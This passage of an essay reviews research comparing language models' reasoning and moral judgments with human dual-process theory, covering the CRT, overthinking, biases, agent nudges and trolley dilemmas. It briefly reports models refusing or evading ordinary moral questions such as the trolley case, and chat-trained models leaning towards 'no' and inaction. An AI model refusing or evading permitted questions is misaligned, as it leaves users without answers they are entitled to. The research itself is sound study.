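Redefining "intuitive" can repair the argument. A single pass arguably fits Evans and Stanovich's definition of a Type 1 process, since it runs automatically on any input. Instant answers are then intuitive by default. But an answer can be intuitive in this sense however complex the computation behind it, and "the model can only be intuitive" no longer implies that trick questions will mislead it.

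Forbidding a model to write out its reasoning doesn't prevent it from calculating silently. When ChatGPT-4 solves a price puzzle immediately, it may recognize the answer or quickly do the algebra. Behavioral tests can hardly distinguish these. The distinction may not matter in De Neys's theory, because well-practiced calculation is the sort of thing that becomes intuitive.

Training can help a model instantly answer problems it once had to reason through in writing, as practice does for people. *Thinker* (2025) trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters to give a fast answer, check it, reason slowly if the check failed, and then briefly summarize the reasoning. The model's fast answers to mathematics problems were right 26.75% of the time on average when training included the summarizing step, compared with 24.84% without it. This is a gain of under two points in one small model, but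 it suggests how deliberation and better intuition could both be behind the improvement since GPT-3, since a model's written reasoning could improve its later instant answers.

### Noticing a conflict, making an effort and stopping

When people deliberate, something has to start the process, keep it going and end it. These steps may work quite differently in models that write long chains of thought.

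People seem to start deliberating when they sense that something is off. *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity* (De Neys, Rossi and Houdé, 2013) found that people who answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem were less confident than they were on a version without the trap. They had apparently detected the conflict but didn't resolve it.

A model with a similar sense should reason longer about questions that are hard or misleading. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites evidence that models tend to reason longer on simple problems than on complex ones. The survey of reasoning models describes answers to trivial problems that are tens or even hundreds of times as long as an ordinary model's, with almost no gain in accuracy.

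Another sign of conflict detection would be noticing one's own mistakes. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested this by having eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, write new CRT puzzles. A valid puzzle needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy a published puzzle. Only 59 of the 256 first attempts were valid. The researchers then told each model which of its puzzles had failed, had it explain why and give itself advice, and let it try again.

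The average share of valid puzzles rose from 23% to 44% on the second attempt. But successes from the first round still counted in the second, so the score could hardly fall, and trying again without advice worked about as well as most kinds of self-advice. When a second attempt failed, it failed for the same type of reason as the first 85% of the time. Reasoning models improved no more than the others. One of them, o4-mini, submitted the lily-pad puzzle, which it described as widely shared but not part of the CRT. On the second try, it defended the choice and submitted the same puzzle.

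The 85% repeat rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few types of failure were so common that Weatherhead and colleagues would have expected 75% by chance. Also, the judges were language models that agreed only moderately with human raters. Still, o4-mini's mistake is hard to reconcile with human-style monitoring, because it named the rule in its chain of thought before breaking it. The mistake also shows that a model can be familiar with a test and still fail to recognize it.

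People and models also differ in effort. Most people find thinking hard unpleasant, and it competes with other tasks, which is one reason they settle for a first answer. A long chain of thought takes up the user's time and costs the company money, but there is no sign that it burdens the model in a comparable way. Its length depends largely on training and settings. Reluctance to make the effort, one of the main reasons people fail the CRT, may therefore have no counterpart in a model.

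In De Neys's theory, people stop thinking when they are no longer uncertain, but models often continue well past that point. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes how reasoning models reach a correct solution, keep going and sometimes revise it into a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks such changes as "flip events" and finds that as reasoning gets longer, each addition helps less and models abandon some correct answers. According to the survey, some models have discarded a correct answer that the experimenters gave them and resumed reasoning.

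Models can also give up on a good idea too early. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a comparison in which models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. A long chain of thought can therefore consist of many short attempts. People also switch between ideas when they are stuck, but models seem to lack a reliable link between how uncertain they should be and how long they keep reasoning.

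### When thinking makes the answer worse

Psychologists have long known that people do some tasks better without deliberating. For example, describing a face in words often makes people worse at picking it out of a line-up. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on six such tasks.

On three of the tasks, a chain of thought hurt the models as well. In the first, the model saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. People pick up such rules from exposure and do worse if they try to put them into words. On this task, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored up to 36 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly. The second task was face recognition. In the third, models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. Models that reasoned in writing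 kept returning to the rule and needed more rounds of practice.

On the other three tasks, written reasoning did not consistently hurt performance. One task was to choose the best apartment based on a long list of features. People who deliberate lose track of features they can't hold in memory, whereas a model has the full list in its input. Liu and colleagues concluded that human failures help predict where a chain of thought will fail, if models share the limitation behind those failures.

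These models are now old, but later work has found the same thing elsewhere. In *BrainBench*, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker wants, where the model has to revise an overly literal first reading. It hurt on some questions about simple physics and the scope of a phrase, because the model sometimes reasoned its way from a correct first answer to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning was associated with more failures, and limiting its length helped. On multiple-choice questions, models often started with an option and then looked for a justification. They did better when they had to reach a conclusion before matching it to the options.

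Hard questions produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, so a link between the two does not prove that length causes the errors. Experiments that control the length are more convincing. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) repeatedly prompted mid-sized reasoning models to wait and think further. Accuracy first rose and then fell. The study attributes much of the early rise to chance. Extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied, which makes it more likely to give the right answer if its usual one is slightly off. As the answers become still more varied, the right one becomes less likely. If this is correct, part of what looks like successful deliberation is closer to trying a wider range of answers. Using the same number of tokens for several separate attempts and taking the most common answer worked better than extending one attempt.

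*The Deterministic Horizon* cites a finding that the best length for a chain of thought shrinks as models become more capable. We would expect this if stronger models solve more of a problem in each pass, and it is another reason to suspect that better intuition explains some of the progress.

### Biases that remain

If models had acquired a general habit of reflection, they should resist other biases as well as those the CRT tests, but the results are mixed. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5 beat people on the CRT but did worse than people on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. They also struggled with the bias blind spot, the belief that one is less biased than others. Belief bias is a standard sign of intuitive thinking in dual-process research, so one would expect a generally reflective model to do better. However,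 neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek v2.5 is a reasoning model, and the scores for people came from earlier studies.

*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with people in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models did better than people on a task with explicit logical rules. The models made humanlike errors on tasks that invite people to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and how often they made these errors varied by model and language. A general ability to deliberate should not depend so much on the language of the question.

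A model's bias can also weaken in one task but not in another. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studied addition bias, the preference for solving problems by adding something when removing something would do. Participants made a grid pattern symmetrical by filling or clearing squares, or edited a summary by adding or cutting words. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both added more than people did. When removing was the quicker solution, people added less. GPT-4o also added less with the summaries, but not with the grids, and GPT-4 added more when removing was quicker.

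The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that this is common, and that biases developers have reduced in one context often return in another. It proposes three sources for these biases: human biases in the training text, features of the transformer that make the order of information matter, and training on the judgments of biased human raters. None of these involves haste, so there is no particular reason to expect slower thinking to correct all the biases.

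*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026) supports this with an experiment in which 3,600 agents, running on six models, bought groceries in a simulated online store. They chose between two products in each of six categories. The store preselected one of the two products for some agents and, for others, labeled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product the store favored, so an agent that ignored the nudge would pick the favored product half the time.

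Agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning effort. But they followed the satisfaction label more often with reasoning, 98% of the time compared with 96%. The effects varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning but only 48% with high effort, so the nudge no longer worked on it. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with high effort.

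*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* takes this to mean that deliberation weakens automatic nudges and strengthens those that work through reflection. The weakening is well supported, but the strengthening is more doubtful as evidence of bias. High customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose between two otherwise identical cartons of milk, and an agent that thinks about it should probably follow the label. The study also contrasts people, who shift between fast and slow thinking as a situation demands, with models whose reasoning level is set by somebody else. Adaptive thinking has since made that contrast less sharp.

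### Humanity's First Exam

Most of these tests score a model on whether it gets a question right, usually on a single attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model gets the same question right every time. The benchmark, released by Google in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. Some are text only, and others are about a picture, such as how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising. They cover 20 elementary skills, including simple arithmetic, everyday physics and following an instruction that goes against the model's natural response.

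The questions come in families of four close variants, so the test can compare a model's ceiling (whether it succeeds at least once within a family) with its floor (whether it succeeds consistently across repeated tries and variants). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and their ceiling was 100%. Their floor averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

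Some of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The benchmark was also designed to find weak spots. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail at everyday questions in general. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models have also improved significantly on the benchmark within six months.

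Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and have published only about a fifth of them, so memory of particular questions can't account for scores of 96% to 98%. But even the best models sometimes solve one question and then miss a close variant, which should not happen if they have fully grasped the skill, however they learned it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi saw the same inconsistency in weaker models, which were wrong far more often.

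Few of the remaining errors resemble the intuitive answer "10 cents". Visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps much less with it than with text and symbolic questions. A model that has miscounted the mugs in an image will reason from the wrong number, however long it continues. The text and symbolic questions are closer to the CRT, and even in late 2026 models still answer them better with written deliberation than instantly.

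## Moral intuition tests and what counts as an error in them

We can check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem against the prices in the question, but we can rarely check an answer to a moral dilemma this way. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who has hit and badly injured a deer. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely and is waiting for the driver's decision. Some people would ask the friend to go ahead and others would not, and no calculation can show that either group is wrong.

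A moral intuition is a moral verdict reached without conscious reasoning. In a model, it is a verdict the model gives without a chain of thought. Such verdicts are easy to collect, but it is hard to tell which are wrong. If a model instantly answers "don't kill the deer", the speed of the answer doesn't make it mistaken. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) argue in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that inconsistency is also harder to dismiss in moral verdicts than in arithmetic. When a model's arithmetic score varies with the wording of the questions, researchers can treat the variation as noise around the correct answers, but they can't do this for moral verdicts, which have no agreed correct answers.

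### Consistency as a substitute for a right answer

Researchers look for verdicts that change with something morally irrelevant, such as the order of the options, the wording of the question or whether "yes" means acting or not acting. If a model gives opposite verdicts on the same case, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody can say which.

Oh and Demberg (2025, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*) applied this criterion to an earlier study of the Moral Machine. In these dilemmas, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 often chose the opposite group. The earlier study had also distributed traits such as age unevenly between the two labels, so a tendency to pick Case 1 could be mistaken for a preference about whom to save. When they used a balanced set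 of cases, some models showed no significant preference on several traits.

Consistency doesn't guarantee a good verdict, since a model could give the same cruel advice every time. A model may also change its verdict when the text hasn't changed, so researchers need to know how often this happens before they attribute a change to the wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this with 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. On unchanged posts, verdicts changed 4% to 13% of the time, depending on the model. Small edits, such as a different location or an extra irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is mostly within that noise. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

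Counting errors in these tests also requires deciding which differences between versions of a question are irrelevant. A model that reverses its advice because "yes" and "no" have changed places is clearly making a mistake. Some verdicts that change when a neutral account replaces a narrator's own version of events may not be errors, because a reader might reasonably trust the neutral account more. The difference between acting and not acting is more contentious still. Many deontologists hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model that leans towards inaction is making a mistake only if acting and not acting are morally equivalent in the case at hand. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes the general point that correcting a model's biases requires choosing which ones to correct.

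### Separating inaction from "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer inaction, or to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. To tell it apart from a bias towards the word "no", researchers have to vary both what happens by default and what "yes" means. In one version of the deer dilemma, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver asks. In the other, the friend will kill it unless the driver intervenes. Researchers can ask two questions about each version, one where "yes" means acting and one where "yes" means doing nothing.

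| Default | Question | "Yes" means | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deer lives | Will you ask your friend to kill it? | acting | 25% |
| The deer lives | Will you refrain from asking? | not acting | 45% |
| The deer dies | Will you stop your friend? | acting | 5% |
| The deer dies | Will you let your friend go ahead? | not acting | 65% |

Three averages describe this model:

"No": (75 + 55 + 95 + 35) / 4 = 65%

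Inaction: (75 + 45 + 95 + 65) / 4 = 70%

The deer dies: (25 + 55 + 95 + 65) / 4 = 60%

Compared with an even split, the model leans towards "no" by 15 points, towards inaction by 20, and towards killing the deer by 10. Only the lean towards killing the deer is an opinion about the deer. The three tendencies don't distort one another's averages, because "no" means inaction in two of the questions and action in the other two, and each outcome is the default equally often.

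If the researchers asked only the first and third questions, "no" would always mean inaction, and the model would choose it 85% of the time. They would overestimate its lean towards inaction at 35 points, because 15 of those points come from its bias towards "no".

### Two biases in chat models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with chat models in four studies. In the first, a representative US sample of 285 people and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) responded to 22 problems. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 of the problems were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

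On the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so a deontological outlook can't fully explain the difference. On the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* suggest that part of this was also a preference for inaction. The models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time on average when it meant changing nothing, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people, but about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

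In the second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" changed places while the physical action stayed the same. Most of the models leaned towards "no" regardless of what it meant, but people did not. The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* names GPT-4o as an exception. The third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. In one example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. A model with a strong "no" bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call. The wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

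The models' omission bias resembles GPT-3-davinci-003's behavior on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), where it made a typical human error even more often than people did. People don't show the "no" bias, so it is evidence against the claim that the models behave like human thinkers.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. One was only pretrained, meaning it had only learned to predict text. Another had been fine-tuned, or trained further, for use as a chatbot. The third, Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases. The pretrained model might have looked unbiased simply because it was bad at answering questions, but this is less likely to explain Centaur's results, since Centaur had learned to answer as participants do. Its results also suggest that the biases come from what chatbot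 training rewards, not from fine-tuning in general. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from the effort to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

However, this evidence comes from three versions of a single model family, Llama, and can't show whether fine-tuning creates the bias or only brings out one that came from pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) proposes testing this by fine-tuning different pretrained models on the same data and the same pretrained model on different data. If the biases come from fine-tuning, models fine-tuned on the same data should share them, whereas if they come from pretraining, models built on the same pretrained model should.

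### Omission bias in 218 dilemmas

Cheung and colleagues used only 13 moral dilemmas. Lee and colleagues started with 680 ambiguous ones and had a language model write two versions of each with opposite defaults, as with the deer. They had a model answer both versions as a utilitarian, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept the 218 dilemmas on which at least two of these personas consistently favored opposite outcomes.

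Eight models then answered without a persona. Lee and colleagues counted "no" to both versions as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. One "yes" and one "no" meant the model had favored the same outcome both times.

| | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
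| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

A model that answered by tossing a coin would say "no" to both versions 25% of the time and "yes" to both 25% of the time. The difference between the first two columns is therefore better evidence of bias than the first column alone. By that measure, seven of the eight models leaned towards inaction and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias.

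This method separates omission bias from opinions about the outcome, but not from the "no" bias, because "yes" means acting in both versions. Some of the 55% rate for Gemma 3 12B may therefore come from a bias towards the word "no". The selection of dilemmas also raised the rates. The average across the eight models was about 30% on the chosen dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of the full set.

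Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts to reduce the bias. Reasoning step by step, or stating a moral principle before answering, lowered the average rate of omission bias, though some answers shifted to "yes" in both versions. Giving a tentative answer and then arguing against it made omission bias more common.

### Intention, victims and emotions

Other tests change a detail of the story and keep the question the same. In a case by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman makes a decision that has either a harmful or a helpful side effect. People are more likely to judge the side effect intentional when it is harmful, which psychologists call the Knobe effect. This looks like an error because the chairman's state of mind is the same in both stories, but it may not be one if "intentionally" partly expresses blame.

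GPT-3.5 was difficult to test on this case because its answers hardly varied. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), it assigned "a lot of blame" for the harmful side effect in all 520 runs. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) allowed for more randomness and used 80 scenarios, half with good side effects and half with bad ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing and not caring that it will kill babies. The models rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10. The table gives the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones.

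| | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same scenarios, and the difference was 3.15. Fine-tuning therefore brought the difference for most of these models closer to the human one, but it took Gemma-2-27B's far past it.

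The pretrained models may lack the effect because they cannot use the rating scale properly. Llama-3.1-8B gave average ratings of 5.59 and 5.35, both near the middle of the scale, as a model with that problem might. Similarly, early GPT models avoided the intuitive errors of the CRT because they did not understand the puzzles. Raimondi and colleagues suggest instead that pretraining leaves a weak asymmetry that fine-tuning amplifies.

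Raimondi and colleagues also tried to locate the effect. They ran each scenario through both versions of a model and replaced the fine-tuned model's internal activity at one layer with the pretrained model's. At the most effective layer, the difference fell to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. They conclude that a few middle-to-late layers encode the bias. But the replacement also discards everything the fine-tuned model's earlier layers computed, so the bias could disappear even if it depends on many layers.

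The virtuous-victim effect is the tendency to judge people more moral because someone has wronged them. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) had models rate the character of Lucia, a student who lends her iPad to a classmate, on a nine-point scale. In one version of the story, the classmate breaks the iPad. This raised Lucia's rating by 0.9 points in ChatGPT 5 Instant (from 7.9 to 8.8) and by 1.4 in ChatGPT 5 Thinking (from 6.5 to 7.9). In an earlier experiment with similar stories, people's ratings rose by 0.5.

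The study is good evidence that the bias survives in ChatGPT 5, but not that it is stronger in Thinking than in Instant. Instant started so close to the top of the scale that its rating could have risen by only 1.1 points, while Thinking's could have risen by 2.5. In a second story, about an assault, Instant gave the full nine points even in the version without a victim, so its rating could not rise, while Thinking's rose by 0.8. The study also used only ten runs per prompt and one story for each kind of harm. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which used dilemmas that ask for a verdict, thinking mode changed only 1% to 9% of answers, depending on the model.

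Emotion matters to both Haidt's and Greene's accounts of moral intuition. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested its effect on models by adding an emotion to short descriptions of everyday behavior, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a seven-point scale. Qwen-3-8B's ratings changed most, rising 1.21 points on average with positive emotions and falling 1.15 with negative ones. The ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. In a separate set of claims about what people deserve, the added emotion reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. When people rated the descriptions, their ratings did not shift systematically with the added emotion.

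The emotion here belongs to the narrator, so the experiment doesn't show how emotion affects the one judging, which is what concerns Haidt and Greene. The narrator's emotion is also sometimes relevant to the judgment. Some of the sentences began with "Out of" followed by an emotion, which supplies a motive, and doing something out of anger can be worse than doing the same thing out of compassion. Remorse, though a negative emotion, made the models judge acts more acceptable, and many people would also count it in someone's favor.

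### Whether moral errors faded in newer models

Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive errors on the CRT nearly disappeared with the ChatGPT models. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) write more generally that the humanlike biases of early models tend to disappear in newer ones. They cite four works for this, including one by Cheung and colleagues, who found that training for chat had probably introduced moral biases.

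Binz and colleagues measured how well models predict the choices of individual participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Models predicted these choices less well after being trained as assistants, and in the Qwen family the loss grew from an effect size of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The newer assistants are therefore less like people than their pretrained versions, but they don't necessarily make fewer errors. The "no" bias, for example, makes a model both less humanlike and less consistent.

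Moral errors do not follow the same pattern as arithmetic ones. Emotional wording only weakly influences the strongest models Saim and Jiang tested, but people don't show this influence, so it was never a humanlike error. Omission bias is humanlike and smaller in larger models, though Lee and colleagues compared sizes within a generation, not older models with newer ones. ChatGPT 5 still showed the virtuous-victim effect. The Knobe effect appeared only after fine-tuning, and in the Gemma family it was strongest in the largest model. Moral and arithmetic errors may differ because training can reward the right answer to an arithmetic puzzle, but on a dilemma it can only reward answers that people or companies approve of.

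*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of older and newer models. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, varying the wording of the question, the order of the answers and their labels. Each bias was measured on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, towards "no", of which −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position as the last option. Sonnet 5's total was only +0.07 or +0.12, depending on the reasoning setting.

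Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and the results suggest that the bias had not simply faded. Sonnet 5 tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, approving when asked about approval and opposing when asked about opposition. The strength of this tendency was +0.26 or +0.32, compared with a negligible +0.04 in Sonnet 4.5. It was strongest in GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, at +0.42, although a pull towards the word "no" may have hidden it in that model's ordinary yes/no bias, which was only −0.08. Claude Opus 5 had several biases without reasoning and only small ones at its highest reasoning setting. Neither release date nor size predicted which biases a model would have. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which covered 52 models, likewise found that updates did not consistently bring models' choices closer to people's.

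Huang's dilemmas are well known and may have been in the models' training data. They also don't measure omission bias, so they can't show whether it has faded. But they show how much of the inconsistency comes from the format. When the models stated their decision in their own words and another model classified it, 97.5% of the responses chose one course of action. These decisions agreed closely with the models' separate numerical ratings of the same options (the median correlation was 0.87). Even models with a strong yes/no bias had fairly stable preferences about the dilemmas, but the answer to a single yes/no question could easily misrepresent them.

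## Whether thinking longer changes a model's moral verdict

The psychologist Joshua Greene holds that deliberation makes people's moral judgments more utilitarian. If written reasoning affects models in the same way, a model should give more utilitarian verdicts when it reasons before answering. Researchers have tested this mostly with the two dilemmas that Greene developed his theory to explain.

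### The trolley and the footbridge

In the trolley case, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In both cases, saving five people means killing one, yet most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man.

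The utilitarian answer to such a dilemma saves the most people, while the deontological answer keeps to a rule against harming someone. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) describes Greene's theory, in which Type 1 processes typically produce deontological judgments and Type 2 processes utilitarian ones. In this theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death causes a strong emotional reaction that deliberation rarely overrides. Pulling a lever causes a weak reaction or none, so more people choose the utilitarian answer.

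In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged both kinds of dilemma. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes the results. Cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas that researchers at the time linked to emotion, and cases like the trolley produced more in areas linked to working memory. People who approved of pushing also took markedly longer to answer, as they would if they first had to overcome a reaction against it.

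In 2008, Greene and colleagues gave 82 students moral dilemmas such as the footbridge case and had some of them attend to a stream of digits while they answered. The extra task slowed the students' utilitarian judgments but not their deontological ones. This fits the theory well, since only utilitarian judgments should need working memory.

### Objections to the theory in people

Quinlan and Cohen point out that the brain activity differed between dilemmas rather than between answers, so the scans gave no evidence that "push him" and "don't push him" come from different parts of the brain.

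They also object to inferring a person's reasoning from their answer. If half of a group would pull the lever, perhaps half the group reasoned as utilitarians and half as deontologists, but the same split would appear if everyone had answered at random or used the same unreliable process. Experiments that label every "yes" as utilitarian reasoning assume the link between answer and reasoning that they are supposed to test.

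The theory also predicts that preventing people from deliberating will make them give fewer utilitarian answers. Rehren pooled 68 studies of this prediction, with 14,003 participants. Some of the studies rushed people, tired them out or occupied their memory, and others told them to think carefully. The average effect was in the predicted direction but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). Small studies with unfavorable results seemed to be missing from the literature, and one standard correction for this changed the estimate to −0.02. The effect was only 0.03 in dilemmas like the footbridge, where the theory predicts the strongest conflict.

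A small effect is still possible. In studies that confirmed their manipulation had worked, the average effect was 0.11, which was statistically significant. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* also lists several experiments in which a memory task reduced utilitarian choices. But in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, which compared 543 people under time pressure with 559 who had to wait before answering, the hurried group gave utilitarian answers slightly more often (48.6% against 45.3%).

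People do judge the two cases differently, but the theory's claim that thinking longer moves a person from one answer to the other is doubtful. Researchers have carried this part of the theory over to language models.

### What the theory predicts for models

If the theory also applies to models, a chain of thought should change few answers in the trolley case, where the first answer should already be "yes", and lead to more "yes" answers in the footbridge case. The reasoning should be mostly about the number of lives.

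The prediction holds only if something in the model plays the role of emotion. A model might instantly answer "no" to pushing the man because most people in its training text do, or because its developers trained it not to endorse violence. Neither is a reason to expect that reasoning will change the answer. Philosophers have written many arguments against pushing him, and a model that reasons for longer might repeat them and become more deontological.

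In both cases, the utilitarian answer is "yes" and requires action, so a model with omission bias, or one that tends to say "no", will look deontological. If reasoning weakens either tendency, the model will seem more utilitarian.

### The "utilitarian turn"

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared two OpenAI models from 2024: GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model. They asked each model about each dilemma 1,000 times. In the prompt, they named the dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and requested a yes or no and the number of deaths.

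GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%, and otherwise evaded the question or refused to answer. O1-mini answered "yes" 99.2% of the time. On the footbridge case, GPT-4o never answered "yes", while o1-mini answered "yes" 40.1% of the time and "no" 19.4%, and refused outright in about a third of its responses. Excluding these refusals, about 60% of o1-mini's responses favored pushing.

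Pfeffer and colleagues called this a utilitarian turn. They wondered whether better reasoners are more susceptible to moral arithmetic because respect for individual rights is harder to express as a calculation. They also acknowledged trying only one prompt per dilemma.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment and varied the wording. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so the reasoning models were o3-mini and o3. The models that answer directly were GPT-4o and a new addition, GPT-4o-mini. One new wording only reversed the order of the options, to "No or Yes". Another described the dilemma in full instead of naming it. The last kept the name but asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how many of each model's 100 responses to each wording were "yes".

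| | Original | Order reversed | Described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trolley** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| **Footbridge** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

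On the trolley case, the difference between the two kinds of model depends on the wording. GPT-4o refused or evaded the original question 69% of the time. When the prompt described the dilemma or asked about permissibility, the refusals disappeared and the model said "yes" almost every time. Himmelreich concludes that the request for personal advice triggered the model's safety training, and that its low score did not reflect a moral judgment.

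This explanation is incomplete. The described version also asks "Should I pull the lever?", so a request for advice cannot be enough to cause refusals. When Himmelreich asked "Should *you* pull the lever?" without describing the case, GPT-4o evaded the question in only 3% of its responses, said "no" in 59% and said "yes" in 38%. Its verdict therefore varied with the wording, as did how often it gave one.

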